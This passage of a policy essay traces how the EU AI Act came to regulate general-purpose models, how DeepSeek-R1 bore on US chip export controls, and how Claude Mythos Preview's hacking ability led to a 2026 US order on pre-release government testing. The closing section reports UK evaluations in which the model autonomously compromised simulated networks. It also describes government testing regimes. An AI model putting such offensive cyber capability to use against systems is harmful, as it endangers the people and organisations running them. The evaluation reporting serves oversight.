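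The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) deleted Article 52a and brought general-purpose systems into the Act through three new articles, 4a to 4c. Any such system that "may be used" in a high-risk way would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy. The draft left out human oversight, which depends more on the setting in which a system is used. The difficulty had come from the concept of intended purpose, and under the draft every reference to it was to be read as a reference to possible high-risk uses.

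The French draft had two large exceptions. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, although a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. It also exempted providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. It is unclear how much this second exception would have allowed, since a company with millions of users could hardly claim that none of them would ignore the instructions.

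Industry groups objected to the French text within months. In September 2022, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a statement from a group of trade associations, called it a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original aim and a threat to AI development in Europe. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' organisations, later warned that the Act as a whole would limit the use of AI in Europe.

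The Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the Act but postponed the decision about which requirements it would face. Its text left the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements in later "implementing acts", which member states help to control, instead of applying them directly. In autumn 2022 the Council of the EU (2022) added that the Commission should consider how companies in the AI supply chain depend on one another. The final version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to adopt these acts and called for a consultation and a detailed impact assessment first. It kept the exception for providers that rule out all high-risk uses.

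The member states' ambassadors approved this version unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it as the Council's "general approach", its negotiating position, on 6 December, six days after the release. The text therefore predates ChatGPT, though its adoption date alone could make it look like a quick response.

### From Parliament's text to Chapter V

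Parliament was still working on its version when ChatGPT came out. According to the Council of the EU's later note on the final text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Parliament's committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but voted in May, and the full Parliament voted on 14 June.

Parliament regulated "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in August 2021 for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament's Article 28b applied to a foundation model before anyone had built it into a product, and put the duties in the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and those whose models generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Spanish presidency, which negotiated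 for the Council in late 2023, concluded in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) that Parliament and the Council seemed to share concerns but had focused on different parts of the supply chain.

France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, then opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper circulated on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. TechInformed quotes the governments as saying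 that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in "the technology itself". The Commission had worked from the same premise in 2021, and the three governments repeated it a year after ChatGPT's release.

Ten days later the Spanish presidency offered a compromise with two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Council of the EU's text based the higher tier on a model's capabilities and reach, and presumed a large reach once 10,000 businesses in the EU had registered to use the model. According to the text, the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when their makers release them. The presidency thus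 doubted that providers could know what their systems were for, although the Commission had relied on them to state this in 2021.

*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a further draft dated 6 December, would have exempted openly published models from most of the rules, but not from the duties for systemic risk. Negotiators reached a political agreement two days later.

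The final law, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Chapter V contains its rules on general-purpose models. The chapter keeps the two tiers and presumes that a model belongs in the higher one if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure the Commission can amend. The duty to carry out standardised evaluations, which the Spanish draft had imposed on every provider, applies only in the higher tier. As the three governments wanted, the law includes codes, and a provider can show compliance by following a code of practice. But the duties themselves are binding, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

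The next table applies each text to an invented company that offers the public a general chatbot.

| Text | What decides whether duties apply | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | The intended purpose | Tell users that they are talking to a machine |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | The intended purpose, which general systems lack | Nothing merely because it released the system |
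| French draft, May 2022 | Possible high-risk uses | Meet most high-risk requirements, unless it is small or rules out such uses |
| General approach, December 2022 | Possible high-risk uses | Meet requirements that the Commission will adapt later, unless it rules out such uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | How general the model is | Assess and reduce risks, and summarise copyrighted training data |
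| Regulation, 2024 | How general the model is and, for the higher tier, how capable | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise training data; in the higher tier, also test it, reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure it |

### What ChatGPT added

The Act would probably have covered general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT, since the Council had agreed on that unanimously. The later changes concern urgency, scope and the kind of duties.

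The Council's general approach let the Commission wait up to 18 months after the law took effect before deciding what providers had to do. Parliament's text and then the final law set out the main duties from the start. The more important change was the wider scope. The Council's text applied to a system because someone might use it in one of the listed high-risk ways, and a company could avoid the duties by excluding those uses in its instructions. Chapter V of the final law applies because of the model's general ability, regardless of the instructions. The duties also became specific to large models. The Council had planned to adapt requirements designed for products like recruitment software, which did not include incident reports on systemic risk or a summary of training data.

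ChatGPT's share in these changes is hard to measure. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, and public debate about extreme risks from AI grew in the same months. Parliament might also have gone further than the Council without either model, as it often does on consumer protection. The order of events fits the view that ChatGPT strengthened rules already on their way, but not the view that the EU had rules because of ChatGPT.

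ChatGPT also contradicted an assumption kept in the Council's drafts, that one company would make a general system and another, the "final provider", would turn it into a product with a purpose. Millions of people used ChatGPT directly, for purposes they chose themselves, with no second company to carry the duties.

### Why this was a missing variable

The Commission's error in 2021 could have been a wrong value, if it underrated what models could do, or a missing variable.

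The Commission's 2021 legal test did not account for the range of things a model can do apart from the use its maker names. Even if the Commission had known exactly how well models would write, translate and program by 2023, a chatbot's maker could still have described it as a text tool, which Annex III would not have listed. A law that placed duties on any model able to do many unrelated tasks would have covered ChatGPT, even if the Commission had badly underrated how well models would perform.

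The two errors are partly connected. If the Commission had expected such capable models, it would probably have looked harder at whether its categories fitted them. Even specialists expected slower progress than occurred, as the 2022 forecasting tournament shows, so the Commission had little prompting from them.

From November 2021, the Council's drafters knew that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, because the Slovenian presidency had noted it. Their mistake was now in how they assigned responsibility, which they gave to the companies that chose a use for the system. They assumed that a company building on a model can find and correct the model's dangers. Stanford researchers had given a reason to doubt this in August 2021, when they warned that everything built on a foundation model inherits its defects.

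Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also gave an early warning, pointing out that the Slovenian text removed all general-purpose systems from the law. The French presidency treated this as a fault and replaced the text within six months, so the warning had some effect, though a limited one. The industry groups argued that duties on general systems contradicted a law based on the risk of particular uses, and on the Act's original terms they were right. The Czech text suited both sides because it accepted the principle of such duties and postponed the details. Officials may also have had a good reason to postpone them, since nobody had yet worked out how to apply requirements for single-purpose products to a model with countless uses.

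### Belief or national interest

France, Germany and Italy may have resisted binding rules in 2023 because they saw the danger differently, or because they wanted to protect companies at home. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described their position as a U-turn under pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, stood to lose from strict rules on foundation models.

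The timing favours this explanation. All three governments joined the unanimous vote for the general approach in December 2022. Over the next eleven months the evidence of what models could do became much stronger, yet they asked for weaker rules. A changed estimate of capability cannot explain a move in that direction. Mistral did not exist at the time of the vote, but eleven months later it had become France's best hope of competing with American developers.

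However, the U-turn may be smaller than it looks, since the general approach had committed the governments to little because member states would keep the final say over the implementing acts. The paper's proposed commitments would also cover large and small providers alike, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. A government that cared only about its own start-ups might have preferred the Spanish compromise, whose heaviest duties would have fallen mostly on American companies. But it might equally have expected its start-ups to soon build models large enough to face those duties.

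None of the quoted passages describes the models as weak. The governments disagreed with Parliament about where risk arises, and they took the use-based view on which the Commission had built the Act. They could therefore hold that view sincerely even though it also served their companies. National interest seems to better explain why they objected when they did, and the use-based view gave them a respectable argument. If so, better information about capabilities would not have changed their position much. They eventually accepted binding duties as part of a wider bargain, with no sign that they had changed their minds about the risk.

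### The United Kingdom's change of course

The United Kingdom, by then outside the EU, also began by focusing on how AI was used. Its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields and proposed no new law at first. Unlike the Commission's original proposal, the paper discussed foundation models, but the government judged it too early to regulate them specifically. Weeks later it put £100 million into a taskforce on these models, and in November, at the international summit at Bletchley Park, it announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a public body to test the most capable models. The institute gave ministers a way to observe the models but no new power over the companies, which let it test their systems voluntarily. The EU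 instead wrote the duties first and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

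## DeepSeek-R1 and US controls on chip exports, 2025–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. Press reports linked it to a training cost of about $6 million. Many people in Washington and on Wall Street had believed that China was well behind and could not catch up without American chips. Within a week, some of them believed instead, no more accurately, that anyone could build a frontier model for a few million dollars.

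### The premises of the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, based the controls on three premises: that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips; that China cannot make such chips in quantity, or buy them if the United States and its allies refuse to sell; and that the American lead is long enough for a delay to matter.

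These were reasonable beliefs in 2022. The strongest models came from American companies with very large clusters of chips, and Chinese chip factories depended on foreign equipment, which BIS also restricted. The difficulty was turning these beliefs into a rule. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, slowed the connections of its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's area. The H800 failed this test, so Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.

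Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese firms.

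A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that were exempt, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Licences for many other countries were likely to be approved up to a national cap, and those for the most sensitive countries were likely to be refused. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models, but only if their makers kept the weights secret. One week after the announcement, DeepSeek published R1's weights online for anyone to download.

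### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. The engineers reduced the effect of the slow connections by having the chips exchange data while calculating. They also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one).

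DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company then made a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. In a first experiment, the model attempted each question 16 times and a program checked the final answers. Training made the attempts that reached correct answers more likely, without using any worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used example answers and further training to turn this prototype into R1, whose reasoning was easier to read.

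| Test | V3 | OpenAI o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was slightly behind in science and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used the scores OpenAI had reported, and the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, which puts DeepSeek about four months behind the first public reasoning model of this kind.

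### The cost of the final run

DeepSeek estimated its training cost by multiplying the number of GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
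| R1, all stages | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The famous $5.576 million training cost is for V3. DeepSeek disclosed R1's much smaller training cost only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper.

DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 is credible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk). Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800's peak speed is nearly 2,000 trillion at 8-bit precision and about 1,000 trillion at 16-bit, so DeepSeek would have used between a sixth and a third of the peak, which is ordinary.

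Readers misunderstood what the $5.6 million figure covered. DeepSeek states in its report that this includes only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs. Yet *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, put the figure at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In August, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still compared $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first comparison implies that a rival model cost $280 million, compared with $100 million in the second. OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost, and neither paper shows that its American figure covers only the chip time of one final run.

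The same data can be used to estimate some of what the published figure leaves out. The main training run occupied the cluster for 54 days. If DeepSeek had owned only these 2,048 chips and had kept them busy for a year, mostly on experiments, the chip time would have come to $36 million at $2 an hour per chip, over six times the published figure. Buying the chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, before buildings, networking, electricity, salaries and data. DeepSeek probably had far more hardware. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, estimated early in 2025 that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though DeepSeek never confirmed this and outsiders could not check it.

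DeepSeek reported its training cost correctly, but readers misinterpreted the figure. Four weeks before the market panic of January 2025, the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gave a total of $5.576 million and stated in the next sentence that this excluded the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments.

### The reaction in January 2025

On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. The sell-off makes sense if investors concluded that AI companies would soon need far fewer chips. President Trump called the release of R1 a wake-up call for American industry and welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on 29 January that DeepSeek had got around the export controls and taken American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there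 was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models.

R1 led investors to doubt that frontier AI needed many chips, while the officials Lutnick and Sacks still believed it did and attributed R1 to theft.

### Distillation

Sacks was referring to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model (the "teacher") many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains a weaker model (the "student") to produce the same text. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computing power, because it does not have to find good solutions by trial and error.

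DeepSeek used the method openly on its own models. It used about 800,000 question-and-answer examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to train six smaller models from the Chinese Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Sacks alleged that it had also used OpenAI's models as teachers, which OpenAI's terms forbid. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of this but did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's paper denies that this was done deliberately in V3's main training, but acknowledges that the web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly.

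In February 2026 Anthropic made more specific accusations. It said three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, and it attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls, so it had a reason to publicise the matter. It did not release the underlying data.

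The case for the controls left out distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The controls limited how many chips a Chinese developer could get, but American companies were selling access to the outputs of their best models worldwide. A developer with few chips could therefore come close to the leaders, though distillation alone would not take it past them.

### Had the controls failed?

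In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He cited Chinese developers' continued progress, Nvidia's loss of most of its Chinese market, and the customers and government support that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had gained. R1 seemed to confirm his view, since DeepSeek had come within months of OpenAI despite the controls.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposite in an essay published in the week of the share crash. He put the cost of training Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold each year. At that rate, matching a $30 million model nine to twelve months later would cost between $7.5 million and $11 million. V3's $5.6 million is a little below this range. Amodei also judged V3 to be level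 with American models seven to ten months older. On his account, cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because a company with a hundred times as many can apply the same methods on a larger scale.

Those who thought the controls were having an effect could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money.

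Both chief executives had a stake in the answer, Huang in selling chips to China and Amodei in keeping them from his competitors. Amodei's argument on cost fits DeepSeek's own data better. R1 did show that BIS had restricted the wrong property in its 2022 rule, which limited connection speed, because DeepSeek's engineers largely overcame that limit with software. But BIS had found this gap and closed it in October 2023, 15 months before R1 came out, by ending legal sales of the H800 to China. R1 was therefore a poor test of the controls in force by 2025.

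### Why policy changed

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. R1 had little to do with the decision, which lobbying and diplomacy explain better than any belief about Chinese AI. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule on the day BIS introduced it, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The Commerce Department said it withdrew the rule because it burdened American companies and offended countries outside the exempt group. Trump was visiting the Gulf states the week of the withdrawal, and the rule would have capped the chips he was promising them. BIS left the older controls on China in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes, and warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US law.

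A belief about capability probably did matter a month earlier, in April 2025, when the government began to require a licence for the H20. The chip calculates slowly but moves data to and from memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at running trained models. Reasoning models like R1 write thousands of tokens per answer, so they take much more computing to run than a chatbot. After R1, a chip that had looked harmless under a rule about training looked less so. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

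The government reversed itself in July, although the H20 had become no less useful since April. Huang had lobbied Trump in person, and Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Lutnick also argued that selling Chinese developers a weaker American chip would keep them dependent on American technology. That argument rests on a belief about capability, but officials could have made it in April too.

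In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the Commerce Department's measure. The reported reasoning did concern capability. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think that the bans were speeding up Huawei's progress, and that selling a chip one generation old would slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. The formal rule of January 2026 added conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For example, exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

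The decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The handling of another control, unrelated to chip quality, suggests how much trade mattered. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, to close a loophole. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, after trade talks with China. The loophole remained, so the suspension must have been a result of bargaining, and the H200 decision came out of the same negotiations. The theory about Huawei may have been sincerely held, but it does not by itself explain the timing or the 25% duty that the government collected on each chip.

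China's response undermined the theory in any case. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials wanted them to use domestic chips and feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. US officials had acted as if they could manage Chinese demand, but Beijing was controlling the same flow of chips with the opposite aim.

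### The reversal of late 2026

US policy changed again in November 2026, and again the cause was something other than a new measurement of Chinese AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe the events in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, of working for China. Huang admitted an affair with her, resigned, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. He says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him. Megaspeed was already under investigation over restricted chips, and on 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted it and six other companies.

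Officials changed their view of where the chips were. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, estimates that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, some of them at military research organisations. He also recalls Nvidia's export-control executives admitting in a 2025 conversation that they had not read news reports on how smugglers worked. Huang conceded to a congressional committee on 1 December that some chips had been diverted, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

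In mid-November BIS also restricted the renting of chips. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H800 rates at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H800s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit, but the 512 chips on which DeepSeek ran R1's reinforcement learning would have been below it. A Chinese company that already has a strong base model could therefore still rent enough chips to repeat the reinforcement learning step that caused the alarm in January 2025.

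The Diffusion Rule was partly a response to the renting, so officials had known about it for at least 22 months by the time they acted. BIS had advised companies that selling computing time was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and the bureau's announcement credits the new text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests a dispute inside the government over whether to act.

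Congress offers the clearest test of lobbying's influence. In 2025 Nvidia helped to get the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. A year later, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed to put three stricter measures into the defence bill. One would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Legislators had heard the arguments about China's AI in both years, but by the second Nvidia's standing had collapsed and the Democrats had won both chambers.

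### How far behind Chinese models are

The premise that the American lead is long enough to matter is the easiest of the three to measure. Early in 2026 Epoch AI calculated from its index of many benchmarks that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by only about three months, but that group includes American models such as Meta's Llama. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

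In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. The center's tests included benchmarks with unpublished questions, which developers cannot train on, and this may explain part of the difference.

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model eight months behind can complete tasks a little under half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, that model can complete tasks only a quarter as long. The advantage that the controls protect may therefore be larger in 2026 than in 2024, even if Chinese developers are still the same number of months behind.

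These measurements cannot show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them, and Chinese developers had smuggled and rented chips throughout. The figures date models from their public release, but an American company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, so its lead over Chinese developers could be longer than the published gap.

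## Claude Mythos Preview and the change in White House policy, 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration regarded mandatory safety testing of frontier models as a burden on innovation. In June 2026 it asked American developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. In between, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. Officials had to judge the danger within weeks, and most of the early evidence came from Anthropic.

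### What the administration revoked and what it kept

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order, published on govinfo, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Days later he signed an order to remove other policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation," according to the text reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

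The administration kept the small testing body that Biden had created in the Commerce Department, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also kept the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic had let the body test their models since August 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the center to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security. Officials therefore objected to compulsory testing more than to testing itself.

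This policy implied that models were not yet dangerous enough to justify a compulsory check. That view was defensible for hacking in January 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in spring 2024, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. But the administration had given up a source of feedback that could have shown when the view stopped being true, and now depended on what developers chose to disclose.

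### Anthropic's announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had needed almost no human help with the examples Anthropic described. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them.

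Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their products first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

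### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had early access to Mythos Preview. It had given models the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones on equal terms, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. In "capture-the-flag" tests, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks.

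Such puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack uses many in sequence. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. It thinks a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

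The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this as the version that Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. The second simulation in the table, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

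| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Each version had only ten attempts, so the gap between three and six successes could be luck, but the newer version also finished a simulation that no other model had finished. Anyone who relied on the first British result would have somewhat underrated the model that the partners had.

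The institute cautioned that its testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulated networks had no defenders and few of the security tools that companies normally use, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

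However, one limit of the test probably lowered the model's scores. The institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while the model was still improving. Many criminal groups could afford a larger budget than that, since 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic had set for its partners, depending on the mix of reading and writing.

### Eight weeks from announcement to order

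In April officials received a briefing on Mythos and held a call with the heads of AI companies. Their own testing center was poorly equipped to advise them. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the administration hired a new director that month and fired him within days. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. On 5 May the government reached new testing agreements with developers, continuing the voluntary approach of the Biden years.

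On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of a broader executive order. The White House had already invited AI executives to the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before the developer released them to other trusted organisations. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. BGR also relays reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had raised concerns hours before the planned signing. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of" the American lead in AI.

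On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order. It cut the maximum period of early access to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies have to consult. No test published in those twelve days had made Mythos look less capable. The new belief about the danger probably explains why there was an order at all, since the administration's wish to stay ahead of China and its reluctance to regulate had not changed since 2025. Mondaq also names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. The worry about slowing American companies better explains the shorter period.

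A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, along with Claude Fable 5. Later in June the government restricted both through an export-control order. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says the resulting shutdown lasted nineteen days, and she also lists a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same period. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an administration that had opposed compulsory tests was taking the company's best models off the market, although their measured abilities had changed little since April.

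### How the order works

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, Executive Order 14409. Section 1 repeats the administration's earlier view, praising its own removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, and then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new questions of national security. Section 3 sets up the testing arrangement:

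1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. They also determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
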